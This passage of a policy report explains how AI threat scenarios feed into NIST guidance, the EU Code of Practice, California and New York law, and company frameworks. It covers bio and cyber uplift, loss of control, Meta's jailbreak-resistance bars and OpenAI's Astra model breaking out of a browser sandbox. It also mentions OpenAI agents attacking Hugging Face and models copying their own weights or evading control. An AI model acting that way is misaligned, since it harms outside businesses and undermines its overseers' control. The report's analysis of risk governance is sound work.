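That last factor differs from the likelihood of an attack. A scenario could score highly on all three even if hardly anyone wanted to carry it out. The likelihood of an attempt matters at a later stage, where the institute expects government agencies to help because they have sensitive information about actors and past incidents. It suggests that agencies could give companies suitable threat profiles. This is sensible because an AI company has no good way to estimate how many people want to carry out a poisoning. But a company that gets no help from an agency has to guess one of the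 most important numbers in its assessment.

Many developers can skip most of this work. The institute considers detailed profiles necessary mainly for models that may advance the frontier of what malicious actors can do. Other developers can compare their model with a proxy. For example, if laboratory studies have shown that model A gives people significant help, a developer might conclude that the risk from model B is manageable because B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory problems. This saves a small company a large expense, but the company's conclusion may be wrong if the comparison is poor or the scenarios behind the original study have gaps.

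### One actor and scenario, from profile to safeguards

NIST gives enough guidance in Appendix D to follow a case from scenario to recommendation, though it doesn't work through a complete one. An example is the lone actor with limited expertise who wants to acquire a known agent and start an epidemic.

This person faces all three kinds of barrier. They lack the practical skills scientists learn in a laboratory, they have no facilities or trusted suppliers, and they may think the plan is hopeless. The scenario is very severe because the disease could spread far beyond the first victims. The model's counterfactual effect could also be large, since the person would probably fail without help, but the same model might add little for a trained scientist with a professional laboratory.

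The AI Safety Institute expects models to help more readily with technical barriers than with operational ones. If a model gave a lone actor good advice but no way to get materials, the danger might remain limited. The developer therefore needs to know how many barriers the model removes and which ones it removes together.

A suitable test would be an uplift study, in which some participants work with the model and others without it. The institute wants participants to have about the same expertise as the actor in the profile, so PhD biologists would be unsuitable here. Participants can work with a harmless agent that poses similar technical problems. The institute recommends measuring their skills at the start instead of relying on self-reports. It also advises looking closely at the best performers, who may represent a significant risk even if the average improvement is small.

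The safeguards depend partly on how much legitimate use each ability has. The institute classes laboratory assistance as "High-Impact Dual-Use", meaning it has important legitimate uses but could also cause serious harm. A developer might therefore restrict it to users who can show they belong to a recognised institution, and monitor them more closely. Help with avoiding suppliers' checks is "Predominantly Harmful", so the developer should try to detect and block such requests. The institute also suggests working with companies that make synthetic DNA to improve how they screen orders, which would strengthen an operational barrier outside the model.

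These recommendations can change with the actor in the scenario. The institute thinks identity checks and access restrictions can manage many risks from unsophisticated actors, and that a developer may not need the strongest protection for its model weights unless its assessment includes sophisticated, well-funded attackers. Adding a state to the list of possible attackers could therefore justify a much larger security budget.

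The two kinds of actor can also interact. If a state stole the weights and they later leaked, the lone novice could run the model without proving their identity to anyone. A developer that assesses each actor and scenario separately could miss this route, because the state doesn't need a novice's help and the novice could not have stolen the weights.

The table that links abilities to their benefits and risks is organized by seven categories of task, such as laboratory automation and the design of new agents, rather than by these actors or scenarios. Each category has a label for its balance of legitimate and harmful uses. The institute acknowledges that mapping abilities along the pathways in threat profiles may be more useful. Such a mapping would show, for example, that blocking one task achieves little if the actor has an easy alternative at the same step.

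### How the cyber profiles differ

For cyber misuse, the AI Safety Institute groups attackers by motivation and sophistication. Defenders usually distinguish hackers working for states from criminals who want money. They can then separate groups that build their own tools from those that use ready-made ones, or spies from saboteurs. The appendix also mentions politically motivated "hacktivists", individuals who simply want to cause damage, and businesses that sell newly discovered software flaws or access to hacked networks.

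The biological scenarios describe particular attacks, whereas most of the high-impact cyber scenarios involve a large increase in attacks that already happen. A model could automate slow work so that each attacker makes more attempts, help attackers succeed more often (which the institute calls "attainment"), or make attacks accessible to more people. The institute also recommends studying famous past attacks. Several of the most costly used worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves.

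Suppose a model automates work that currently takes 20% of the time an attack requires. Each attack then takes 0.8 times as long, so an attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many attempts. If nothing else changes, the harm rises from a baseline B to 1.25B, so the model's marginal risk under this approach is 0.25B.

The same reasoning extends to all three effects, because total harm is roughly

attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per successful attack

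If the model also increases the number of attackers and the success rate by 10% each, the three modest increases together would raise the total harm by about half, to 1.10 × 1.25 × 1.10 ≈ 1.51 times the baseline.

The institute warns that real cases are unlikely to be this simple. The increase could be smaller if the extra targets are harder to break into than the usual ones, or larger if cheaper attacks attract new criminals or make poorer victims worth attacking. The baseline is also uncertain, because it should include lost business and the cost of defence as well as direct losses.

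For rare disasters, the institute suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 1.5%, it would add $50 million a year in expected damage. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence applies to this estimate too.

Developers have better evidence for the cyber estimates than for the biological ones. Many organisations collect data on cyberattacks and their costs, but the institute notes that little historical data exists on chemical and biological attacks. Testers can also let a model attack a realistic, isolated copy of a computer network, while a biological test usually has to use a harmless substitute.

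Blocking misuse is harder, however, because a request for a deceptive supplier email may look just like a request for an honest one. The institute therefore gives more weight to monitoring accounts over time and to staged release. A developer could let trusted organisations use a model to find and fix flaws before opening access to everyone. But fixes take time to spread, and many old systems can no longer receive them, so a hospital with ageing equipment might gain little from the head start.

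In the cyber profiles, people who want to misuse a model may be skilled hackers who could break into the developer's systems and steal the weights. The institute asks developers to consider defences against attackers up to and including states. The lone actor in the biological example gives developers much less reason to consider such defences.

### Representative scenarios and adequate coverage

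No developer can study every actor and attack in detail. In Appendix D, the AI Safety Institute recommends choosing "representative threat profiles" that are most relevant to the model's abilities. Developers can then select representative scenarios with different scales of harm, including to health, the economy and national security, and rank them by the three factors above.

The institute never defines "representative". Its main guidance is to include different scales of harm, but a set of scenarios can do that and still be narrow. For example, five biological scenarios could range from a dozen victims to a million and all involve a lone amateur who orders materials online. That set would cover severity very well but leave out every organised group. One change in how suppliers screen orders could also make all five scenarios out of date.

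In the main text, NIST asks for more documentation. A developer should record its list of profiles, how it selected them and how it judged their coverage adequate, and should have a plan for updating the list. A reviewer could use these records to question the choices, for example by asking why a company left out states. But NIST gives no measure of adequate coverage, and it is unclear what a developer would have to show beyond having thought about the question. In the cyber appendix, NIST does ask whether tests cover the variety of relevant real-world tasks, but broad tests cannot make up for leaving an actor off the list.

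Secrecy makes this harder to check. The institute encourages companies to share information about threat profiles with one another and the public to build common knowledge. For chemical and biological risks, it suggests publishing the general framework, the broad categories of actor, the ranking factors and how the company chose its experts. Detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios and newly discovered routes to harm may be suitable for sharing only with a limited group.

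There are good reasons to withhold details. A complete scenario with realistic steps could help the kind of person it describes, and an attacker could use even a list of the most worrying gaps to decide where to look. But a reader who knows only that a company considered "non-state actors" cannot tell whether it considered the right ones. The institute mentions government agencies and outside evaluators as possible recipients of sensitive information, and they could check the choices the public cannot see.

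NIST's advice on cyber risks favors more disclosure. It suggests that companies share their full reasoning and estimates where possible, so that other specialists can challenge the assumptions. When these are too sensitive to share, NIST suggests publishing at least the method, the data sources or the open questions.

### What changed between the drafts

The July 2024 draft had no appendices on particular weapons or attacks, and its threat profile was simpler, covering the capabilities of concern, the actor and the malicious tasks. The January version adds the chain of tasks and how the model helps with each one. A developer following the July draft could have described the hospital attack as "criminals use deceptive emails to spread ransomware". Under the January version, the developer would also have to list the other steps and show which ones the model makes easier.

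The AI Safety Institute also changed the order of work. In the July draft, developers were to write profiles, assess their impact and then estimate what the planned model could do. The January draft puts the capability forecast first. This helps developers avoid spending time on attacks the model can't help with, but it also makes the choice of scenarios depend more on a forecast that may be wrong.

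In a larger change, by January the institute had dropped its July instruction that developers set a threshold for unacceptable risk for each profile. Developers still consider their "risk tolerances", but the emphasis is on matching safeguards to capabilities. Such thresholds would have given reviewers something definite to check, provided developers could estimate the risk well enough to compare with them.

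Several passages also became milder. The July draft listed changing, delaying or cancelling a release as options, but the corresponding practice in the January version mentioned only changing or delaying it. For models too dangerous to protect, the July advice included not developing the model, while the January advice referred to significant changes of plan, including a delay if necessary. The institute also removed a recommendation that the people who receive a company's risk information be independent and able to disclose failings publicly.

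Some of the changes resemble requests made during the public consultation. NIST does not attribute its revisions to particular commenters, and several groups may have asked for the same thing, so the similarities do not show who persuaded it.

RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) called for more specific recommendations on threat profiles, risk thresholds and bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding problems. A later draft made the threat profiles much more specific. On bounties, it added only a suggestion to learn from software companies' existing programmes, and it dropped the instruction to set risk thresholds.

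Schuett and colleagues had argued that developers should not decide whether to release a model by comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold. They wanted the guideline to include capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do and which safeguards are in place. The January draft moves towards their view by linking safeguards to capabilities, but it doesn't tell developers to set capability thresholds. The institute also added advice for cloud companies and for businesses that adapt models, both of which GovAI's comments had discussed. It mentioned physical security, as GovAI had suggested, and recommended more checks of predictions against real-world results, which is similar to GovAI's request that developers validate their estimates.

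Other requests from the GovAI researchers had less visible effect. They wanted developers of the most capable models to prepare a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The January draft recommends providing evidence that safeguards are adequate, but not a complete safety case. The researchers also asked for advice on monitoring AI agents after release. The cyber appendix covers how attackers might use agents, but the main practice on monitoring does not mention agents.

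The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* recommended restructuring the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from before training to the analysis of incidents. In January, the AI Safety Institute added a diagram that places the objectives along this life cycle but kept all seven in the same order.

The second draft appeared in the last month of Biden's presidency. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The draft still contains the definition that the institute copied from the order, but the order is no longer in force. The draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act, which a president cannot revoke, so revoking the order did not by itself remove every basis for the guidelines. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the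 Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The January 2025 text is a draft for public comment, so it would be inaccurate to present it in late 2026 as a finished NIST standard. Its practices were voluntary even before Trump revoked the executive order. Companies can still use its threat profiles, and legislators and other standards bodies can borrow from them.

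## How threat scenarios enter law and codes of practice

NIST's draft guidelines are voluntary. In the European Union, the law requires companies that provide the most capable AI models to assess certain dangers, and those that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to writing scenarios for those dangers. California and New York wrote the outlines of a few scenarios into their laws.

### From the AI Act to four specified risks

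The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for models "with systemic risk". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the stricter rules currently apply to a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it, must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

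Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products other companies build on the model. Helping one person write a threatening letter is not a systemic risk in this sense, because a much weaker model could do it too.

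Recital 110 of the EU AI Act gives examples of systemic risks from general-purpose AI models. A recital explains the purpose of a law and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties of its own. The examples are major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, and the list is not exhaustive. The recital also lists risks that "international approaches" had already identified. These include lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, and disinformation or loss of privacy that threatens democratic values.

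The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, has a shorter list. It contains four "specified" risks, which signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious actors to develop or use such weapons
- loss of control: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
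- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation: distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting

The drafters cite recital 110 of the Act, and the international approaches it mentions, as a basis for this list. Three of the four risks follow the recital closely. Manipulation follows it less closely, because the recital mentions disinformation in general, while the Code covers only strategic attempts to influence large groups or powerful people. The same passage of the recital also mentions bias and privacy, which are not among the four. The Code gives loss of control much more attention than NIST did, whose drafts never developed the evasion of human control into a scenario.

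Providers don't have to sign the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods. CSET expects regulators to presume that a company that keeps to the Code also complies with the Act, which makes signing attractive, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral supported the Code in July 2025, while Meta announced that it would not sign.

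### How a risk becomes a scenario

Under Measure 2.1, signatories automatically include the four specified risks in their list. They must also look for others, starting from the five types of harm in the Act's definition. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and sexual images of children. Signatories consider past incidents, near misses and what they know about similar models. They then keep the risks that meet the legal definition, considering factors such as how quickly the harm could happen and whether it could be reversed.

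Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires signatories to develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk on the list. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate.

Under Measure 3.3, signatories build on the scenarios to model each risk, which means working out the pathways through which the harm might come about. They must use methods that are at least "state of the art" and must take into account their test results and other evidence. They then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, Measures 2.1 and 2.2 produce the list of scenarios, and the later steps supply a likelihood and a consequence.

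For the ransomware attack on a hospital, the provider would use tests to judge which steps the model makes easier. The provider would then estimate how many more attacks would succeed as a result and how many patients those attacks would harm.

The scenarios also affect how rigorously a provider must test. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario, such as a skilled criminal group. A scenario about a lone amateur requires less skill from testers, although the Code separately requires state-of-the-art testing methods.

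A provider can also use its scenarios to argue that a new model needs less scrutiny. The Code lets signatories treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one if they foresee no materially different scenario, the model scores at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks, and there is no other reason to think the risk has grown. Such a model does not need independent outside testing.

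This slightly favours vague scenarios. A company whose only scenario is "criminals use the model for cyberattacks" will rarely see a need to change it for a new model, while a company that has described each step is more likely to notice that the new model can navigate a network without help. The benchmark condition should catch many of these cases, but only if the benchmarks test the ability that has changed.

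### What "appropriate" leaves to the provider

The European Commission's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines "best practice" as what model providers accept as best at the time. A regulator deciding whether three scenarios are enough may therefore first have to find out how many scenarios other companies write. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario only as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise", which is no more helpful. NIST does name the parts that a threat profile needs.

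Suppose one company covers cyber offence with a paragraph about criminals and hospitals, and another writes twenty detailed scenarios involving states, criminals and AI agents that nobody told to attack. The Code sets no minimum number of scenarios, so the first company has not fallen short on that count. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could still object that one paragraph about hospitals is not suitable for a risk that covers critical infrastructure in general. But it would have to argue the point, and the company could reply that the hospital case represents the others.

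There are good reasons not to fix the number, format or level of detail of scenarios. If a rule required ten scenarios, a company could comply by writing ten versions of the same hospital attack. A format built around an attacker would fit loss of control poorly, because there may be no attacker. The drafters also wanted the detail to be proportionate to the risk, so a model with little ability in chemistry would not need a long study of chemical weapons.

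Flexibility for providers makes their assessments harder to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also reports that evaluations have largely focused on ordinary public release and have covered trusted access programmes less consistently, though these programmes can change a model's biological risks. A company whose only scenario involves an amateur using the public version may not assess the risk of someone stealing a trusted scientist's account.

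Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model, including the results of their risk modelling and the reasons they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The report does not have to list the scenarios separately, but the Office can ask for records of key decisions. The public sees much less, and CSET criticises the Code for requiring companies to publish summaries only under limited conditions. The regulator could find out that a company's only biological scenario was unrealistic, but an outside expert may never learn this.

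### Making manipulation concrete

The vagueness of Measure 2.2 matters most for harmful manipulation, because the familiar examples are less precise than those for weapons or cyberattacks. In its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy called this category's mention of democratic processes a step in the right direction but found the language abstract. It wanted the Code to name concrete threats, such as the use of AI to suppress votes.

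A scenario of this kind might involve a political group that wants to lower turnout in a region where its opponents are popular. The group uses a model to hold private conversations with thousands of voters, identify those who support the other side, and persuade them that their polling station has moved. The capability is personalised deception over several exchanges, and the harm is that people who wanted to vote do not.

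A developer can test whether the model can hold these conversations and whether volunteers believe it. Estimating how many real voters would go to the wrong place is much harder, because many would check the address or hear the right one from a neighbour. Safeguards are also difficult, because an honest campaign that tells people where to vote needs almost the same abilities.

Evidence from actual use could help. The Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office presented ways for companies to assess systemic risks using information about how a released model is used. In the election scenario, a company might find many accounts having nearly the same conversation about polling stations. That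 would show someone was attempting the scheme, but not how many people failed to vote.

The taskforce also discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' safety policies. These cover cases where a company might proceed with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The Office wanted companies to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

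### The dispute over fundamental rights and democracy

In March 2025, eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about a draft of the Code. They objected that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the negotiators insisted they had never meant assessing these risks to be optional.

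The negotiators also argued that the drafters had confused two questions: whether the stricter rules apply to a model, and which risks its provider must then assess. The model's capabilities are one way to decide the first question. But once the rules apply, in the negotiators' view, the provider has to assess every kind of systemic risk the model poses, with no further test of how severe or significant each one is. They added that, constitutionally, a code may not narrow something essential that the legislature has decided. The drafters were independent experts appointed by the Commission, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

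The case for a narrower list rests on the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(65). Suppose a model rates job applications from women lower than equally good ones from men. That would seriously harm fundamental rights, but a small, old model could do the same, so the harm is arguably not specific to the most advanced models. This phrase is a problem for the negotiators' argument, because it is part of the Act's definition of the risk as well as its method of classifying models. But the phrase cannot justify dropping fundamental rights altogether. If only a very capable model could read millions of private messages and work out who opposes the government, the danger would meet both parts of the definition.

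The drafters compromised in the final text. Signatories must now look for risks to fundamental rights and society, and must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. But the drafters kept the condition that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. They also kept rights and democracy off the list of specified risks, except for a mention of both under manipulation. In the text, the drafters do not attribute these choices to the letter, so it is unclear how much the negotiators influenced them.

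A provider must now consider whether its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination, but it can conclude that the model does not. It would then have no duty to write scenarios about discrimination, although it would have to describe how it searched for risks. It cannot reach that conclusion about cyber offence. The specified risks also have a stricter test of acceptability, because signatories must define measurable levels of model capability for them but may use other criteria for the remaining risks if such levels are unsuitable.

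The Commission has since described the duty more broadly than the list of four specified risks might suggest. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, it named threats to fundamental rights alongside those four among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. A public statement does not change the Code, but it would make it harder for a company to claim that it had to address only the four.

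### The first requests from the AI Office

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines.

The Office soon sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under the Act. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, so he saw the process closely. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and lists the safety topics as security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The list does not include the number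 or detail of scenarios.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response.

The best-known incident was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such an incident would reveal a gap in a company's list of scenarios if the list didn't include its own agents attacking an outside business. If the list did include this, the Commission could ask why the company had considered the risk acceptable.

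These requests for information do not establish that either company broke the rules. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers warned that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build its own capacity to check those declarations. That would help with test results, which an expert can try to reproduce. Deciding whether a set of scenarios is "appropriate" would still require judgement, and the Office has not yet shown publicly how it would decide.

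### Damage thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of these companies must publish a framework for dealing with "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

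- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This law does not require developers to write scenarios, but each entry already contains part of one. The law also includes a form of marginal risk, since it excludes dangers from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This settles part of the baseline problem, because a company cannot excuse its model on the grounds that a rival's foundation model gives the same answer.

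The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a higher threshold for injuries. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from the same four kinds of weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that largely replaced its definitions with California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

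The American definitions leave out some scenarios that the EU includes. The election scheme falls outside California's law because it involves no deaths, property damage or listed conduct. If criminals direct the model throughout the ransomware attack, the attack does not seem to meet California's cyber definition, even with a hundred patients seriously injured, because humans were overseeing the model. The same attack can qualify if an AI agent carries it out alone.

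The earlier hospital example shows why the form of a rule matters. Suppose many hospitals use the same model to sort arriving patients, and 60 people die over several months because it mistakes heart attacks for heartburn. Nobody attacks the hospitals, and the staff can switch the model off at any time.

| Rule | Does it cover the accident? |
|---|---|
| Closed list: the Code's four specified risks | No. It involves no weapon, cyberattack or manipulation, and the staff kept control. |
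| Open list: the Code's five types of risk | Possibly, as a risk to public health that is specific to high-impact capabilities. |
| Damage threshold alone: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Yes. |
| SB 53 | No. The model did none of the listed things, and the deaths may not be a single incident. |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | No. Fewer than 100 people died or suffered serious injuries. |

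The open list leads to the hardest argument, which is over whether the risk is specific to advanced models. A provider could argue that it is not, because a weaker model would confuse the two conditions even more often. A critic could reply that hospitals would never give this job to a weaker model, and that the deaths happened because the model was good enough for doctors to trust. Both claims could be true, and the Code does not settle which matters more.

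The original RAISE Act might have covered the accident if 120 people died, no human meaningfully intervened, and a person who sorted patients so badly would have been guilty of a crime such as reckless killing. If the same mistake by the model killed 40 people, the damage threshold alone would exclude the accident.

A developer also has to apply these rules before anyone has died, so it would need to predict how many hospitals will use the model, how often the model will be wrong and how often a nurse will notice the error. Small changes in those guesses could move the estimate across the threshold, from 40 deaths to 60.

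## How AI companies turn threat scenarios into capability thresholds

California's law measures harm in deaths and dollars, which a developer can only guess at before release. Many developers instead use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defines each threshold by an ability that matters in a threat scenario. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted nine company policies with such thresholds, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

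The wording of these policies can have legal consequences. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. For example, a court may have to decide who counts as a novice if a company has promised safeguards for any model that can help "novices".

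### From an outcome to a safeguard at Meta

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, lists eight catastrophic outcomes and twelve threat scenarios that could lead to them. They cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

Meta starts from outcomes because it expects them to change less than models do. An outcome has to meet four criteria:

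- Experts can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path.
- The harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- It is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way today without general-purpose AI.
- The damage is immediate, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

Meta's framework excludes harms that build up slowly, which Meta handles through other processes. It also leaves out nuclear weapons for now, because Meta thinks a lack of materials holds attackers back more than a lack of information. The requirement to simulate a scenario makes testing possible, but it can exclude a serious danger that nobody yet knows how to test. For example, Meta lists an AI system copying its own weights out of the company as a subject for further research rather than as one of the twelve scenarios.

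Next, Meta's staff and outside experts write the scenarios. The ransomware attack on a hospital would fit the first cyber scenario, in which attackers break into an organisation with security typical of its kind. The attack counts only if frontier AI makes it significantly cheaper or faster.

Meta then looks for the abilities that would make the scenario possible. Its examples here include writing personalised phishing emails on a huge scale, creating malware that common defences miss, and mapping a complex network faster than a professional. Its harder tests also cover any step that currently holds attackers back. For the hospital attackers, that could be navigating the network rather than writing the emails.

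A model reaches Meta's "High" threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios. Meta defines a substantial contribution as a material factor in the outcome, which still takes a good deal of judgement to apply.

For cyberattacks, testing begins with simple challenges, such as breaking into one poorly defended machine. Meta rates a model "moderate or lower" if it scores below 75% in every category. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a fairly unreliable model can reach 75%. If the attempts are independent and each has a 13% chance of success, the score is

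1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

A sensitive test suits this stage, and NIST likewise advises beginning with easy, inexpensive tasks. Meta provisionally rates a model that reaches 75% as High and will not release it in that form until harder tests are complete. The rating would be confirmed if, for example, the model carried out a complete attack on a realistic company network in any of ten attempts without setting off standard defences.

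Meta can release a High model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". In its example for biological weapons, the model must refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of requests in a particular test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. A model could therefore pass this part of the assessment while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the requests that use those tricks. Meta may set a higher figure for more dangerous models, but it gives no calculation that connects either percentage to the likelihood of a real attack.

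Meta also uses different baselines at different stages. When it chooses outcomes, it compares them with what people could do without general-purpose AI, but the control group in its uplift studies can use existing AI models. This brings back the problem that each release can look harmless compared with the last. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question on which companies might benefit from common practices.

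### Meta's revised thresholds

Under the first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, the main question was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the model was essential to it. A model that halves the cost of an attack a skilled group could already carry out isn't essential to that attack, so it would not have met the old standard, but it could meet the new one. More models should therefore reach the High threshold.

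At the same time, Meta softened the measures it takes when a model reaches a threshold. The measure for "Critical" changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the measure for "High" changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta still has to hold a model back if it cannot reduce the risk enough, but the decision now depends more on whether the safeguards are good enough, which Meta's own executives judge.

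Meta promises to record a justification for each change in the framework's change log, but the entry for the new measures only describes them. Oddly, the security rules also commit Meta to protecting the weights at the Critical threshold only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition they don't attach to the less dangerous High threshold.

In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta calls the revised framework "more rigorous". This is fair in some respects, because the new version adds loss of control, names the executives responsible and commits Meta to publishing a report with each major release. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, for example, gives the evidence behind Meta's decision to deploy the Muse Spark model under the new framework. Such reports let outsiders compare Meta's promises with at least some of the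 results.

### Who the thresholds have in mind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has High and Critical thresholds, but defines them differently from Meta. Anthropic's 2025 policy and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework each describe the attacker in a different way.

| Threshold | Actor | Help that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, High, chemical and biological | Small groups with low or moderate skill, or well-resourced experts | Being a material factor in a scenario | No outside release until safeguards reduce the risk |
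| OpenAI, High, chemical and biological | A novice | Meaningful help with a known, severe threat | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical, chemical and biological | An expert, or no human at all | Help with a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle alone | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy, weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help with making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Stronger protection against misuse and theft of the weights |
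| Google DeepMind, September 2025, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in "reference scenarios" that adds severe expected harm | Review of a safety case before general release, and stronger security |

Skill and resources are different things. A chemistry student with no money fits Anthropic's description, while a wealthy group of amateurs might fit OpenAI's but have too many resources to fit Google DeepMind's. A company that tests its model with students would learn little about what the wealthy group could do by hiring people and buying equipment.

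Google DeepMind's threshold also depends directly on its reference scenarios. If they all involved one kind of weapon, a model that helped with another kind could remain below the threshold, even with the threshold's wording unchanged.

The companies disagree about which harms need a threshold. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised the framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, and the EU's Code requires signatories to assess it. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document on how its practices align with the Code and California's law, but its *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for its work on the most serious risks.

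### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws (zero-days) of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

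On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold. It released the model two days later.

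OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence, which came from laboratory tests in which Astra tried to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. Company experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, it escaped the browser's protections, although the experts later found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's security features. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. In the operating system test, it took Astra no more than 12 hours to find a way to turn an ordinary user's permissions into full control.

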